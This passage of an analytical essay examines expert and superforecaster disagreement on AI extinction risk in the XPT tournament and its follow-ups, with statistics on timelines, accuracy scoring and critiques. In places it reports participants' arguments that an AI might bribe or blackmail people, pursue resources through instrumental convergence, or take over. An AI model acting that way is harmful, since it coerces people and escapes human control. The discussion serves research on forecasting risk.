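Conditional forecasts are hard to make, though, and some of these were unstable. FRI asked about "escalating warning shots", in which AIs cause mass deaths twice before the end of the decade, with more victims the second time. In ten-minute forecasts, the median concerned participant would have raised the risk of existential catastrophe to 37% after such events. When the same people spent about an hour on the question, their median was 17%, lower than where they had started. FRI also tested the rankings by repeatedly resampling the participants. The concerned group's top questions were reasonably stable, but much of the order among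 the sceptics' questions was noise.

### Powerful AI by 2100 and what comes after it

The third hypothesis, about the longer term, produced the results most relevant to timelines. FRI defined "powerful AI" as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median sceptic gave it a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave it 88%. Disagreement about whether powerful AI will arrive this century therefore can't explain why the concerned group thought catastrophe about 170 times as likely as the sceptics did. The groups may still have expected it in different decades, since someone who expects it around 2035 and someone who expects it around 2085 could both give it a 90% chance by 2100.

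The sceptics and the concerned group disagreed about when AI would become dominant. FRI asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future and have at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median year was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Three sceptics answered "never".

The sceptics expected powerful AI within 77 years but did not expect it to take charge for another 350. Several thought a long tail of important tasks would still need people, as had happened with driverless cars. They expected robots to lag behind software, and companies and governments to adopt new systems slowly. The sceptics gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but that people would not deploy it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group. Concerned participants replied that AI would speed up its own development,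 and that an AI without robots could bribe or blackmail people into acting for it.

The largest disagreement about timing by a fixed date was over economic growth of more than 15% in a single year by 2070. The concerned group gave this a 43% chance and the sceptics gave it 2%, and even the highest sceptic was below the lowest concerned participant. But suppose the sceptics had accepted the 43% and kept their conditional forecasts, which were 0.5% with such growth and 0.1% without it:

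0.43 × 0.5% + 0.57 × 0.1% ≈ 0.27%

The sceptics' own 2% gives about 0.11% by the same method. If they had agreed completely with the concerned group about growth, their estimate would have been two and a half times as high, but still far below the concerned group's. That would have closed about 17% of the gap on the logarithmic scale used for the follow-up survey. If the concerned group had adopted the sceptics' 2% instead, only about 2% of the gap would have closed. These figures are rough because they are products of medians, but they are consistent with the survey's finding that timelines explain a small share of the gap.

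The share is so small partly because participants disagreed about what rapid growth would mean. Ten thought it would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no effect. Vincent, a concerned participant, would have gone from 30% to 60%, reasoning that an AI able to transform the economy would also be powerful enough to do great harm. Stella, also concerned, would have fallen to 1%. The question counted only production under human control, so to Stella such growth would show that people had learned to control very capable systems.

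### A thousand years of risk

At a participant's suggestion, FRI also asked about less extreme outcomes over longer periods. The bad outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population, and average human well-being below 4 on a 10-point scale.

| Median forecast | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI causes a listed bad outcome before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
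| The same, between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| The same, between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| No listed bad outcome in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

Over the thousand years, the concerned group put the chance of a bad outcome at 40% and the sceptics put it at 30%. The sceptics' medians for the three periods add up to nearly 40% rather than 30%, because medians for separate periods need not add up to the median for the full span. The concerned participants placed nearly all the danger in this century, while the sceptics spread it over the next ten centuries. The same tendency appeared on a smaller scale in the follow-up survey when the deadline for extinction moved from 2100 to 2200.

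The longer horizon accounts for only part of the narrowing, although Rosenberg and colleagues present this as disagreement that shrinks over longer horizons. Adding the milder outcomes cut the ratio between the groups from about 170 to 4.6 for the period before 2100. Extending the period to a thousand years cut it further, to 1.3. On a logarithmic scale, about three-quarters of the narrowing came from the broader list of harms.

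The remaining disagreement was largely about whether an AI would kill everyone soon. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI would *intentionally* cause extinction by 2100 was 12%, about 800 times the sceptics' estimate. Their estimate of the chance that people would use AI to cause extinction was only about 18 times the sceptics'. The sceptics were more pessimistic about people using AI to make life miserable, for instance through a surveillance state. They put the chance at 4%, compared with the concerned group's 2%.

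Much of the remaining argument was about what goals an AI would have. Sceptics thought the range of possible goals was huge and that few of them required killing people. Concerned participants answered that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and no one to interfere, an idea called instrumental convergence. Several sceptics accepted that this could happen but wanted to see it in real systems before giving it much weight.

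### Different starting points

FRI's fourth hypothesis was that the groups disagreed about more than AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and elaborate predictions usually fail. The concerned group started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived. Both agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but the sceptics thought the extraordinary claim was that humanity would die out after surviving for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it was that people would survive alongside something much smarter.

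A concerned participant called Teshi described two ways of setting up the problem. Sceptics listed the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants listed the things that must go right for it to survive. This choice can change the estimate greatly, even when the probabilities of the individual steps are moderate. If extinction requires five failures, each with a 50% chance given the ones before it, its probability is about 3%. If survival requires five successes, each with an 80% chance given the ones before it, the probability of extinction is about 67%. Arguing about any single step does not settle which setup to use.

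The groups also trusted different people. Each group's most informative question for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If three of the five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant would lower their own estimate to 6%. Of the nine sceptics who answered that question, seven wouldn't change their estimates. This was also the crux most likely to widen the gap, by about 10% for the median pair.

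This hypothesis is plausible but has the weakest support, because FRI inferred the worldviews from discussions about AI and didn't test them on other subjects. One commenter on the summary argued that the concerned group's trust in long theoretical arguments might be special pleading unless its members reasoned that way about other questions too. Another suggested that the difference came from the subject, because anyone who predicts an unprecedented event has to explain why the future will differ from the past, while a sceptic can cite past experience.

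### A small and selected sample

With 11 people on each side, one person can move a median, as one did in each group. The way FRI chose them is a bigger problem. A commenter who had taken part said that failing to persuade superforecasters picked for their low estimates is very different from failing to persuade randomly chosen ones. Another participant, one of the two experts on the sceptical side, thought the result was still informative, because 80 hours of debate could have exposed flaws in the sceptics' early thinking and raised their forecasts by a few points.

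The selection also limits what the project can teach us about the tournament. The sceptics started at 0.1% and the concerned participants at 25%, while the tournament's superforecasters had given a 0.38% chance of extinction and its AI experts 3%. FRI was therefore studying a much wider disagreement between more extreme groups, and the reasons for it may differ from those behind the disagreement in the tournament.

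Nor can the sceptics' forecasting records settle who was right, since several concerned participants had strong public records of their own.

Some people who worry about AI would also reject the definition of catastrophe. One commenter expected most AI takeovers to leave many people alive and the economy growing, and thought FRI's definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes that AI takeovers might cause. FRI replied that it had also asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years. The sceptics gave that a 1% chance and the concerned group gave it 32%, a much smaller ratio but still a large gap. That question also excludes takeovers that kill few people.

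## Whether one person's timeline predicts that person's risk estimate

AI experts expected advanced AI earlier than superforecasters did, and they thought extinction from AI was more likely. It doesn't follow that the superforecasters with the earliest dates were the most worried superforecasters. Two groups can differ on both questions even if, inside each group, a person's date gives no clue to their estimate of the risk. This table uses ten invented forecasters:

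| Superforecasters: advanced AI | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Experts: advanced AI | Experts: extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 0.2% | 2036 | 2% |
| 2055 | 0.9% | 2041 | 8% |
| 2060 | 0.4% | 2046 | 3% |
| 2065 | 0.1% | 2051 | 1% |
| 2070 | 0.6% | 2056 | 5% |

The invented medians are close to the tournament's real ones. To see whether early dates go with high estimates, one can rank each group by date, starting with the earliest, and by risk, starting with the highest. A rank correlation compares the two orders. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. For *n* people, with *d* as the difference between a person's two ranks, the formula is:

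1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

In each group of five, the squared differences add up to 20, so the correlation is 1 − 120 ÷ 120 = 0. Ranking all ten people together gives 0.58, but only because the experts gave both earlier dates and higher estimates.

In the 2023 collaboration, the two groups of 11 didn't overlap in their forecasts of either existential catastrophe or 15% economic growth by 2070. The rank correlation across all 22 people would therefore be about 0.75 even if the two forecasts were unrelated within each group, and about 0.50 even if, within each group, the people who expected growth most were the least worried. FRI had picked the participants for their views on risk, so a high correlation would mostly reflect that selection.

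If forecasters base their risk estimates partly on their AI timelines, a forecaster who comes to expect advanced AI 20 years sooner should raise their estimate of extinction risk. But if both answers come from something else, such as a general expectation that the world will change dramatically, the risk estimate might not change at all.

### The most and least worried participants

The Forecasting Research Institute's list of the tournament's main findings includes a correlation between estimates of different risks, but not one between timelines and risk estimates. Hadshar's posts on AI risk and AI timelines don't give one either. The working paper, which is about 750 pages long, could still contain one.

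The closest evidence on this question is a comparison that Karger described to Rodriguez and Harris. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) compared the median forecasts of the third of participants most worried about AI with those of the third least worried, looking for questions on which they differed greatly. It found few such differences in the short run. A reader commenting on FRI's announcement quotes the working paper as reporting "surprisingly high levels of agreement" between the most and least concerned forecasters on the 45 shorter-run questions.

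Those 45 questions probably included the advanced AI question and the Bostrom question. Everyone had to answer the questions about the risks, while only a few dozen people answered these two. If the 45 did include them, the comparison came close to testing whether worried people had earlier dates. The most worried third presumably also contained more experts than the least worried third, which should have produced some difference in dates even if worry and dates were unrelated among experts and among superforecasters. But broad agreement across 45 questions could hide a large disagreement on one or two of them, and Karger was talking about the short run.

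Karger also thought that experts who disagreed about the cost of the largest AI training runs didn't disagree much about risk. Spending on training is one of the main inputs to many timeline forecasts, so this is some evidence against a strong link between timelines and risk estimates. But this is Karger's impression, not a published figure, and very few AI experts answered the questions about computation.

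*Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports the same pattern for the tournament as a whole. Participants agreed much more about nearer-term AI developments than about AI's risks, although AI experts gave somewhat earlier dates for certain abilities. For the date by which an AI would have written at least three *New York Times* bestsellers, Karger gave medians of 2038 for AI experts and 2050 for superforecasters. This 12-year gap is close to the 14-year gap on the advanced AI question, and neither looks large compared with the eightfold difference in estimated extinction risk.

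The exception was economic growth. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that forecasts of growth above 15% in a year were "associated with risk" and thought they pointed to a key reason for the groups' disagreement. But this question is as much about AI's effect on the economy as about when AI arrives. Karger illustrated the association with the medians of superforecasters and AI experts, which can't show whether it also holds within either group. Participants in the collaboration disagreed about whether rapid growth would make catastrophe more or less likely, and these opposing views would largely cancel out in a correlation.

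### What short-run agreement can and can't rule out

Karger and colleagues found in their journal article that strong proponents of AI risk made extreme forecasts only about the distant future. If these people were worried because they expected unusually fast progress, their forecasts for 2024 would probably have been at least slightly unusual too.

Forecasters who disagree about when advanced AI will arrive might still make similar short-term forecasts, because rapid and moderate growth look alike at first. Karger noted that exponential curves are hard to tell from flat lines near the start. Suppose one forecaster expects the capability of the best AI systems, on some measure, to triple every year, while another expects it to quadruple. Their forecasts differ by a factor of only 1.8 after two years, but more than 300 after 20. The first might expect advanced AI decades after the second,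 even though their forecasts for 2024 would be within the normal range of disagreement.

So the short-run agreement is mainly evidence against one kind of timeline disagreement, in which the worried participants expected a dramatic leap by 2024. It is much weaker evidence about people who expected advanced AI in 2040 or 2060, the dates on which the two groups differed.

### Worry about other risks

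Nuclear weapons are a useful comparison because they already exist, so nobody can disagree about when they will arrive. Karger reported that nuclear experts gave a median 0.5% chance that these weapons would cause human extinction by 2100, while superforecasters gave 0.07%. That gap of about sevenfold is close to the eightfold gap for AI. The nuclear experts were different people from the AI experts, and there were only 12 of them. Still, something other than disagreement about timelines can evidently produce a gap this large between specialists and superforecasters.

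People's forecasts of different risks are correlated, which also suggests that something more general than timelines influences their estimates, though the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) summary gives no coefficient. Karger suggested to Rodriguez and Harris that people might disagree about how well regulators would respond to any threat, as well as about how fragile the world is. A reader of FRI's announcement conjectured that neurotic people start with a strong sense that the world is dangerous, and recommended giving participants a personality test.

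However, the experts' median estimate for extinction from natural causes such as asteroids was 0.004%, virtually the same as the superforecasters'. Karger had wondered beforehand whether experts would give higher numbers for all risks, perhaps because they were worse at handling small probabilities, and took this result as evidence against the idea. There are estimates of how often large asteroids hit the Earth, and the two groups diverged on risks that had no such record.

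Individuals disagreed widely even about these natural causes. Excluding zeros, the 95th percentile forecast was about 66,000 times the 5th. On a logarithmic scale, that range is about 86% as wide as the range for AI extinction. Opinions about AI can't explain such large differences in forecasts about asteroids and volcanoes, so much of the spread in the AI forecasts may come from differences in how people turn "extremely unlikely" into a number.

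Such habits could add noise that hides a real link between timelines and risk. A general disposition could also create a false link. Someone who finds dramatic change easy to imagine may give an early date for advanced AI and a high chance of extinction without basing either estimate on the other. Another pessimist might expect a world war to halt AI research, and so give a late date for advanced AI and a high estimate of risk from nuclear weapons.

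Knowledge of the arguments is another possible influence. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety and that those least familiar with them were also the least concerned about catastrophe. The arguments may be persuasive, or it may equally be that people who are already worried read more about safety. Either way, a study of timelines and risk should record how much each person has read, because someone who has read a lot about AI safety will also have come across many forecasts that AGI will arrive soon.

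### The people who best predicted others' forecasts

Participants with higher reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk from all sources, not just AI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Hadshar's medians for the top fifth of each group, 16 superforecasters and five AI experts, cover 2050 as well as 2100:

| | All superforecasters | Top-fifth superforecasters | All AI experts | Top-fifth AI experts |
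|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 0.002% | 1.1% | 0.08% |
| AI extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.088% | 3% | 0.24% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 0.46% | 5% | 0.5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 1.82% | 12% | 3% |

Among the top fifth of scorers, the groups were much closer on extinction by 2100, with a ratio of 2.7 between them, compared with 8 among all participants. On extinction by 2050, they were about as far apart as in the full sample, with a ratio of 40 compared with 37.

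In the table, all AI experts together placed about 37% of the century's extinction risk before 2050 (1.1% ÷ 3%). The five top scorers placed 33% of it there, although they thought extinction by 2100 was less than a twelfth as likely. If the top scorers were less worried because they expected AI later, they should have placed a larger share of the risk after 2050. Instead, they seem to have lowered the risk in both halves of the century by about the same proportion. This evidence is weak because, with five people, each median is a single person's answer. The top superforecasters did show the expected pattern, with the share before 2050 falling from about 8% to 2%.

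In the 2023 version of the report on the returns to science, Clancy favored the lower estimates, putting the chance that the superforecasters were right and the experts wrong at about three in four, mainly with biological disasters in mind. One reason was that people with lower estimates had been better at predicting others' forecasts. Clancy also cited signs of a pessimism bias among people with high estimates and "scant evidence" from track records.

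The first of these reasons is weaker than it looks, because the superforecasters' higher scores may just reflect their familiarity with one another. The journal article's finding that strong AI-risk proponents overestimated others' forecasts doesn't independently confirm it, since anyone who overestimates others' forecasts will get a low reciprocal score. Even a very poor prediction of what superforecasters think doesn't show that a person is wrong about AI.

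The two groups predicted the *experts'* forecasts about equally well, which counts in the superforecasters' favour. If everyone had assumed that others thought as they did, the experts should have done better, because they would have been guessing their own group's views. The superforecasters must therefore have understood something about people unlike themselves. FRI could also score everyone only on their predictions of the experts' forecasts. If the people with low risk estimates still scored best, familiarity with other superforecasters couldn't be the reason.

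The track records provide little evidence. Clancy describes a 2014 report by Gary Ackerman, in which futurists and biosecurity experts estimated the probability that various groups would attack with biological weapons between 2013 and 2022. The midpoints of their estimates implied 2.75 attacks, and there was apparently one. The forecasters may not have been too pessimistic, because if attacks happen independently at the rate they expected, there is a 24% chance of seeing one or none.

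### What the public data could show

The Forecasting Research Institute has published the tournament forecasts with an anonymous ID for each participant and a list of the experts' specialties, so anyone could calculate the missing correlation by matching each person's date for advanced AI with their estimate of extinction risk. The difficulty is that few people answered both questions.

At most 34 superforecasters and nine AI experts gave a date. Researchers usually call a correlation significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. That requires a correlation of roughly 0.34 among 34 people and 0.67 among nine. Only five AI experts answered the Bostrom question, so their rankings on the two questions would have to match perfectly, or be perfectly reversed, to reach the 5% level.

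The true correlation may well be smaller than that, even if timelines matter to everyone. Suppose all forecasters multiply the chance that AGI arrives in time by the chance that it then causes extinction, and that the two numbers are unrelated. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation between the first number and the final estimate is then the spread of the first divided by the spread of the final estimate. The middle 90% of the tournament's forecasts of AI extinction covered about 5.6 powers of ten. If the middle 90% of the forecasts of AGI ran from 3% to 80%, they would cover only 1.4:

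1.4 ÷ 5.6 = 0.25

A study of 34 people would have about a 30% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.25, and raising that chance to 80% would take around 120 people. A correlation near zero in the tournament's data would therefore mean very little, because with 34 people it would be compatible with a true correlation from about −0.34 to 0.34.

Rank correlations suit such uneven answers best. An ordinary correlation would depend heavily on the one participant who put the risk near 92%, and on a logarithmic scale it couldn't include the seven who answered zero. In a ranking, the zeros tie for last place, and a forecaster who answers "never" for advanced AI comes after everyone who gives a year. Superforecasters and experts have to be ranked separately, for the reason the invented table shows, and the two correlations can then be averaged. Using all 24 experts who gave a date, and not just the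 AI specialists, would lower the threshold for the average to about 0.27.

The analysis should also control for general pessimism, using each person's forecasts of other risks. If *T* is the ranking by early dates, *A* the ranking by AI risk and *O* the ranking by other risks, the partial correlation between *T* and *A* is:

(r(TA) − r(TO) × r(AO)) ÷ √((1 − r(TO)²) × (1 − r(AO)²))

Suppose early dates have a 0.35 correlation with AI risk estimates and a 0.30 correlation with estimates of other risks, and the two kinds of risk estimate have a 0.70 correlation with each other. The partial correlation between early dates and AI risk, controlling for other risks, is then (0.35 − 0.21) ÷ 0.68, or about 0.21. If the original correlation had only just passed the significance test, the partial correlation would not pass it.

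It matters which other risks the study controls for, because a person who expects AGI soon may also expect it to help terrorists design pathogens. Controlling for biological risk would then remove part of the effect that the study is trying to measure. Natural extinction risk is a better control, because nearly everyone in the tournament forecast it and a person's AI timeline should not affect their estimate of the risk from asteroids.

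Some problems would remain. Forecasts from the first stage would be best, because participants had not yet read one another's arguments, but Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that too few people had answered the shorter-run questions by then. Participants could also choose whether to answer extra questions, so those who forecast when advanced AI would arrive may have been unusually interested in it. The tournament probably missed people at both extremes, too. Three superforecasters told Karger that they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong about these risks, while some of the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce them. Missing people at the extremes usually makes a correlation look weaker than it is.

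The follow-up survey would be a better test, because FRI can match 78 superforecasters' and 21 AI experts' survey answers on AGI by 2070 with their tournament forecasts of AI extinction. The thresholds would fall to about 0.22 for superforecasters and 0.43 for experts, but the public files don't include the survey's answers.

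## The 2025 scoring of the short-run questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, covering bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute published the scores that September in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. This was the first chance to check whether either group was better at forecasting real events.

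FRI measured accuracy in standard deviations from the median participant. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles on a bell curve, and the difference was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. A comparison sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which is about the 3rd percentile.

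Individual participants failed to beat two very simple rules, which were to predict no change and to extend the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts may have done slightly better than the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that many of the questions suited such rules because they asked about unlikely events that didn't happen or about quantities that change slowly.

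This also makes the near-tie between the groups less informative. Suppose two forecasters give an unlikely event a 1% and a 5% chance, and it doesn't happen. Their Brier scores are 0.0001 and 0.0025, almost the same, although the second forecaster thought the event five times as likely. Questions like this are a weak test of who would notice a sudden change coming.

### AI moved faster than expected and green technology slower

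AI did change suddenly, and both groups underestimated it. Three of the resolved questions were about scores on standard tests of language models: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). Another was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

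| Observed outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The AI experts may have done better partly because they were less confident. The working paper had reported that the groups gave similar forecasts for these three tests in 2030, but people can agree on the most likely score and still differ in how sure they are of it. For example, if two forecasters both expect a score of 65 on a test and their uncertainty follows a bell curve, one with a standard deviation of 15 points gives about a 9% chance that AI will score at least 85, and one with a standard deviation of 25 points gives about 21%. The second forecaster has therefore given more probability to the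 result if AI does score that high.

Dividing the experts' probability for each of the four outcomes in the table by the superforecasters' gives rough likelihood ratios of 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7, which multiply to about 65. A ratio that high would be strong evidence that the experts were the better guides to AI progress, but multiplying assumes the outcomes were independent, and they weren't, since the same improvements in language models probably contributed to all of them. Treating them as a single surprise gives a ratio of only about 2.8, and the right figure is presumably somewhere in between.

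AI has since solved mathematical problems well beyond Olympiad level. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow in September 2026, and that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to first solve a Millennium-type problem in about 2054.

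Both groups, however, overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from climate experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

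Superforecasters expected less technological change than experts on both AI and climate. This made their forecasts less accurate on AI but somewhat more accurate on climate, which may partly explain why the two groups were about equally accurate overall. This pattern also makes it hard to describe the AI result as a general failure of the superforecasters' method. Starting from the assumption that things change slowly works well for most subjects, but AI was an exception.

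### Accuracy and beliefs about risk

FRI had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run forecasts to trust. It divided participants into quarters by accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and compared each quarter's median estimates of the risks by 2100. The more accurate participants were not noticeably more or less worried about extinction than the less accurate ones. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

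This weakens one of Clancy's arguments for preferring the lower estimates of risk, which was that the people who gave them had high reciprocal scores. So far, people who gave lower estimates have tended to be better at predicting other people's forecasts, but not at predicting events.

A near-zero correlation between accuracy and risk estimates doesn't prove there is no link between skill and those estimates. Accuracy on 38 questions is a noisy measure of skill, and noise pulls correlations towards zero. Suppose the true correlation between skill and risk estimates is 0.3, and 40% of the variation in accuracy scores reflects skill, with the rest due to luck. The expected observed correlation is then 0.3 × √0.4, or about 0.19. With 110 people, roughly the number who finished the tournament, that is at the threshold for statistical significance, so a study would miss the link about half the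 time.

The accuracy scores also mix AI with hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on the AI questions alone may not be a better guide to AI risk, because all four results in the table surprised people in the same direction. A score calculated from them would mainly identify the participants who had expected fast progress, whether or not they had good reasons.

### What the errors mean for timelines and for risk

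The AI results are fairly direct evidence against the superforecasters' timelines. Their median date for advanced AI was 2060, and some teams that argued for late dates dismissed the latest language models as hype. Within three years, those models' successors had reached scores that superforecasters had thought very unlikely. The 2060 estimate should now move earlier, and the AI experts' estimate of 2046 probably should too, though by less.

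The effect on extinction risk is smaller, as the follow-up survey's numbers show. Superforecasters gave extinction by 2100 a 1% chance if AGI arrived by 2070, and their other answers implied about 0.11% if it didn't. If they raised their probability of AGI by 2070 from 13% to 90% and changed nothing else, their estimate would become:

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 0.11% ≈ 0.91%

This estimate is four times the 0.225% that the superforecasters gave in the tournament, but less than half of the 2% that the AI experts in the survey gave before any of these results were known. The same revision would raise the experts' estimate to about 5.5%. The ratio between the groups would fall from about nine to six.

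This calculation assumes that learning about the pace of AI wouldn't change anyone's view of what happens once AGI exists, but it might. A superforecaster could have given a low conditional estimate because slow progress would leave governments plenty of time to respond, and that reason is weaker now. The pace of AI doesn't affect other reasons for doubt, such as the difficulty of reaching remote populations or the belief that an AI would have no motive to kill people. High test scores also haven't yet been followed by dramatic economic change. Todd, who thinks nearly everyone underestimated AI, notes that there had been no large effects on GDP or employment by October 2026, as most forecasters had expected.

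### Are the probabilities too unreliable for policy?

Some critics think that no amount of scoring will make forecasts of extinction usable. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) start from the principle that a state that restricts people's freedom, for instance by forbidding companies to release AI models openly, owes them a justification they could reasonably accept. They argue that a probability can't provide that justification unless there are grounds for it.

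They see only three possible bases for it. The first is a set of similar past events, such as car insurers use. For AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The second is theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. The nearest equivalent for AI, comparing the computation in a machine with that in a brain, relies on much less certain assumptions and doesn't address control.

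Narayanan and Kapoor call the XPT the most elaborate and well-executed exercise of its kind, and take its results as evidence that forecasts based on personal judgement are worth little. The middle half of the AI experts' forecasts of extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, while three-quarters of the superforecasters were at or below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor think the written rationales contained the same sort of speculation about superintelligent machines that anyone might offer.

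Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a good track record can't justify trusting a forecaster's unexplained estimates of very small risks, because track records can't show who exaggerates them. They imagine a forecaster, Fay, who always knows and reports the exact probability of an event. Greg does the same, except that he never goes below 1%. Greg's floor affects only one event in 100, and on those events it worsens his Brier score by at most about 0.01², so his average disadvantage is around one in a million. Luck causes far larger differences, and Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure of Fay coming out ahead. With the logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily, it would take about a hundred million.

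These enormous numbers apply only if Fay and Greg forecast different events, so that each has separate luck. In a tournament, they would answer the same questions and get identical scores on everything with a probability above 1%. By a rough calculation, about 100,000 questions would then be enough under either rule, or about 1,000 if every event had a chance below 1%. A simpler check is to count how many of the events happen. Someone who gives a 1% chance to each of 500 independent events expects five to happen. If the forecasts are right, the chance that none happens is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%.

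So a large enough set of questions could in principle show whether forecasters exaggerate small risks, though 38 are far too few. Narayanan and Kapoor have a stronger argument when they doubt that skill at forecasting other rare events would transfer to AI extinction risk. A forecaster might be well calibrated on a thousand rare coups, floods and bank failures and still have no idea how likely AI is to cause extinction.

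They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People often go into AI research because they believe AI will change the world, and people who worry about catastrophe may be more likely to take up forecasting. Scoring rules may also push estimates up. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose the upper end of their range. This argument is weaker than it looks, because an estimate close to the upper end can be correct given the forecaster's beliefs. Someone who thinks the chance is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%, for example, should report the average, 0.505%. The XPT also didn't pay people for the accuracy of their own long-run forecasts.

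Narayanan and Kapoor would choose the superforecasters' numbers if policymakers had to use one group's, because trained forecasters have outperformed specialists in past research. The 2025 scores do not support that preference, since the two groups were equally accurate overall and the experts did better on AI questions.

One reader of the essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. They answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom. This is a reasonable rule for deciding who has to justify a law, but it doesn't show how likely extinction is, and a government that leaves AI alone is also risking other people's lives.

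Another reader argued that the forecasts are less useful even if they are accurate, because policymakers need to know how much a particular measure would reduce the risk. A single probability already includes whatever precautions the forecaster expects people to take, so someone could give extinction a low probability *because* they expect strict regulation. Climate scientists can describe a world without mitigation, but this is much harder for AI, since companies work on making their systems controllable simply to sell a better product.

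The disagreement over the XPT is narrower than the essay's title suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such forecasts as academic work, and they praise the tournament's openness about its methods. Karger defends the numbers modestly, as a common reference point that helps people see where they disagree. Researchers can still investigate whether forecasting skill carries over to unusual questions. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that nobody knows how far their performance will fall on other kinds, including conditional forecasts such as the chance of extinction given AGI.

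Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, because skill at predicting some milestones is evidence of skill at predicting others. By that standard, the 2025 results are a fair test of the groups' timelines, though not of their estimates of extinction risk. Narayanan and Kapoor worry, however, that milestone terms such as AGI are too vague to forecast.

### The timeline questions in late 2026

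The tournament's two main timeline questions are still open. By late 2026, no single system was known to have passed all four tests in the advanced AI question, although leading models almost certainly meet two of the requirements.

AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with many proposed tests of general intelligence. The results leave little doubt that Astra can answer questions across fields. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many subjects. Astra can probably also solve the interview-level programming problems in APPS, since, according to Todd, AI had already scored 53% on the harder competition problems in LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2025.

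The case is less clear for *Montezuma's Revenge*. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test where a system must explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without instructions. It scored 99.9% with a setup that preserved its reasoning between requests. A model that can do this could probably learn an Atari game in 100 hours, but these scores don't show that directly. A few participants had predicted in 2022 that developers might never bother to demonstrate it.

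The largest gap in the evidence is on the two-hour adversarial Turing test. AGI Society could cite imitation game results only from earlier GPT models, not from Astra. Metaculus has two similar questions about AGI, and both were still open in the second half of 2026, with median dates of September 2027 for the easier one and November 2030 for the harder one. When the tournament closed, the medians were 2028 and 2040.

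The AI experts' 90% range for advanced AI began in 2029 and the superforecasters' began in 2035. If a system passes all four tests before 2029, the date will be earlier than both ranges, but if this happens between 2029 and 2034, it will fall outside only the superforecasters' range.

The Bostrom question is harder to follow because it depends on what one person chooses to call AGI. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that he would affirm its existence by 2030, and the five AI experts who answered gave 9%. *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning* (Al-Sibai, 2025) reports that in September 2025 Bostrom thought the world was "on the track towards" AGI, which implies that it had not arrived. A year later he said that AI agents had attained human-like consciousness for all practical purposes, according to NDTV's *Artificial Intelligence Sentient, Self-Aware* (2026). Consciousness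 is different from general ability, however, and he is not known to have affirmed that AGI exists.

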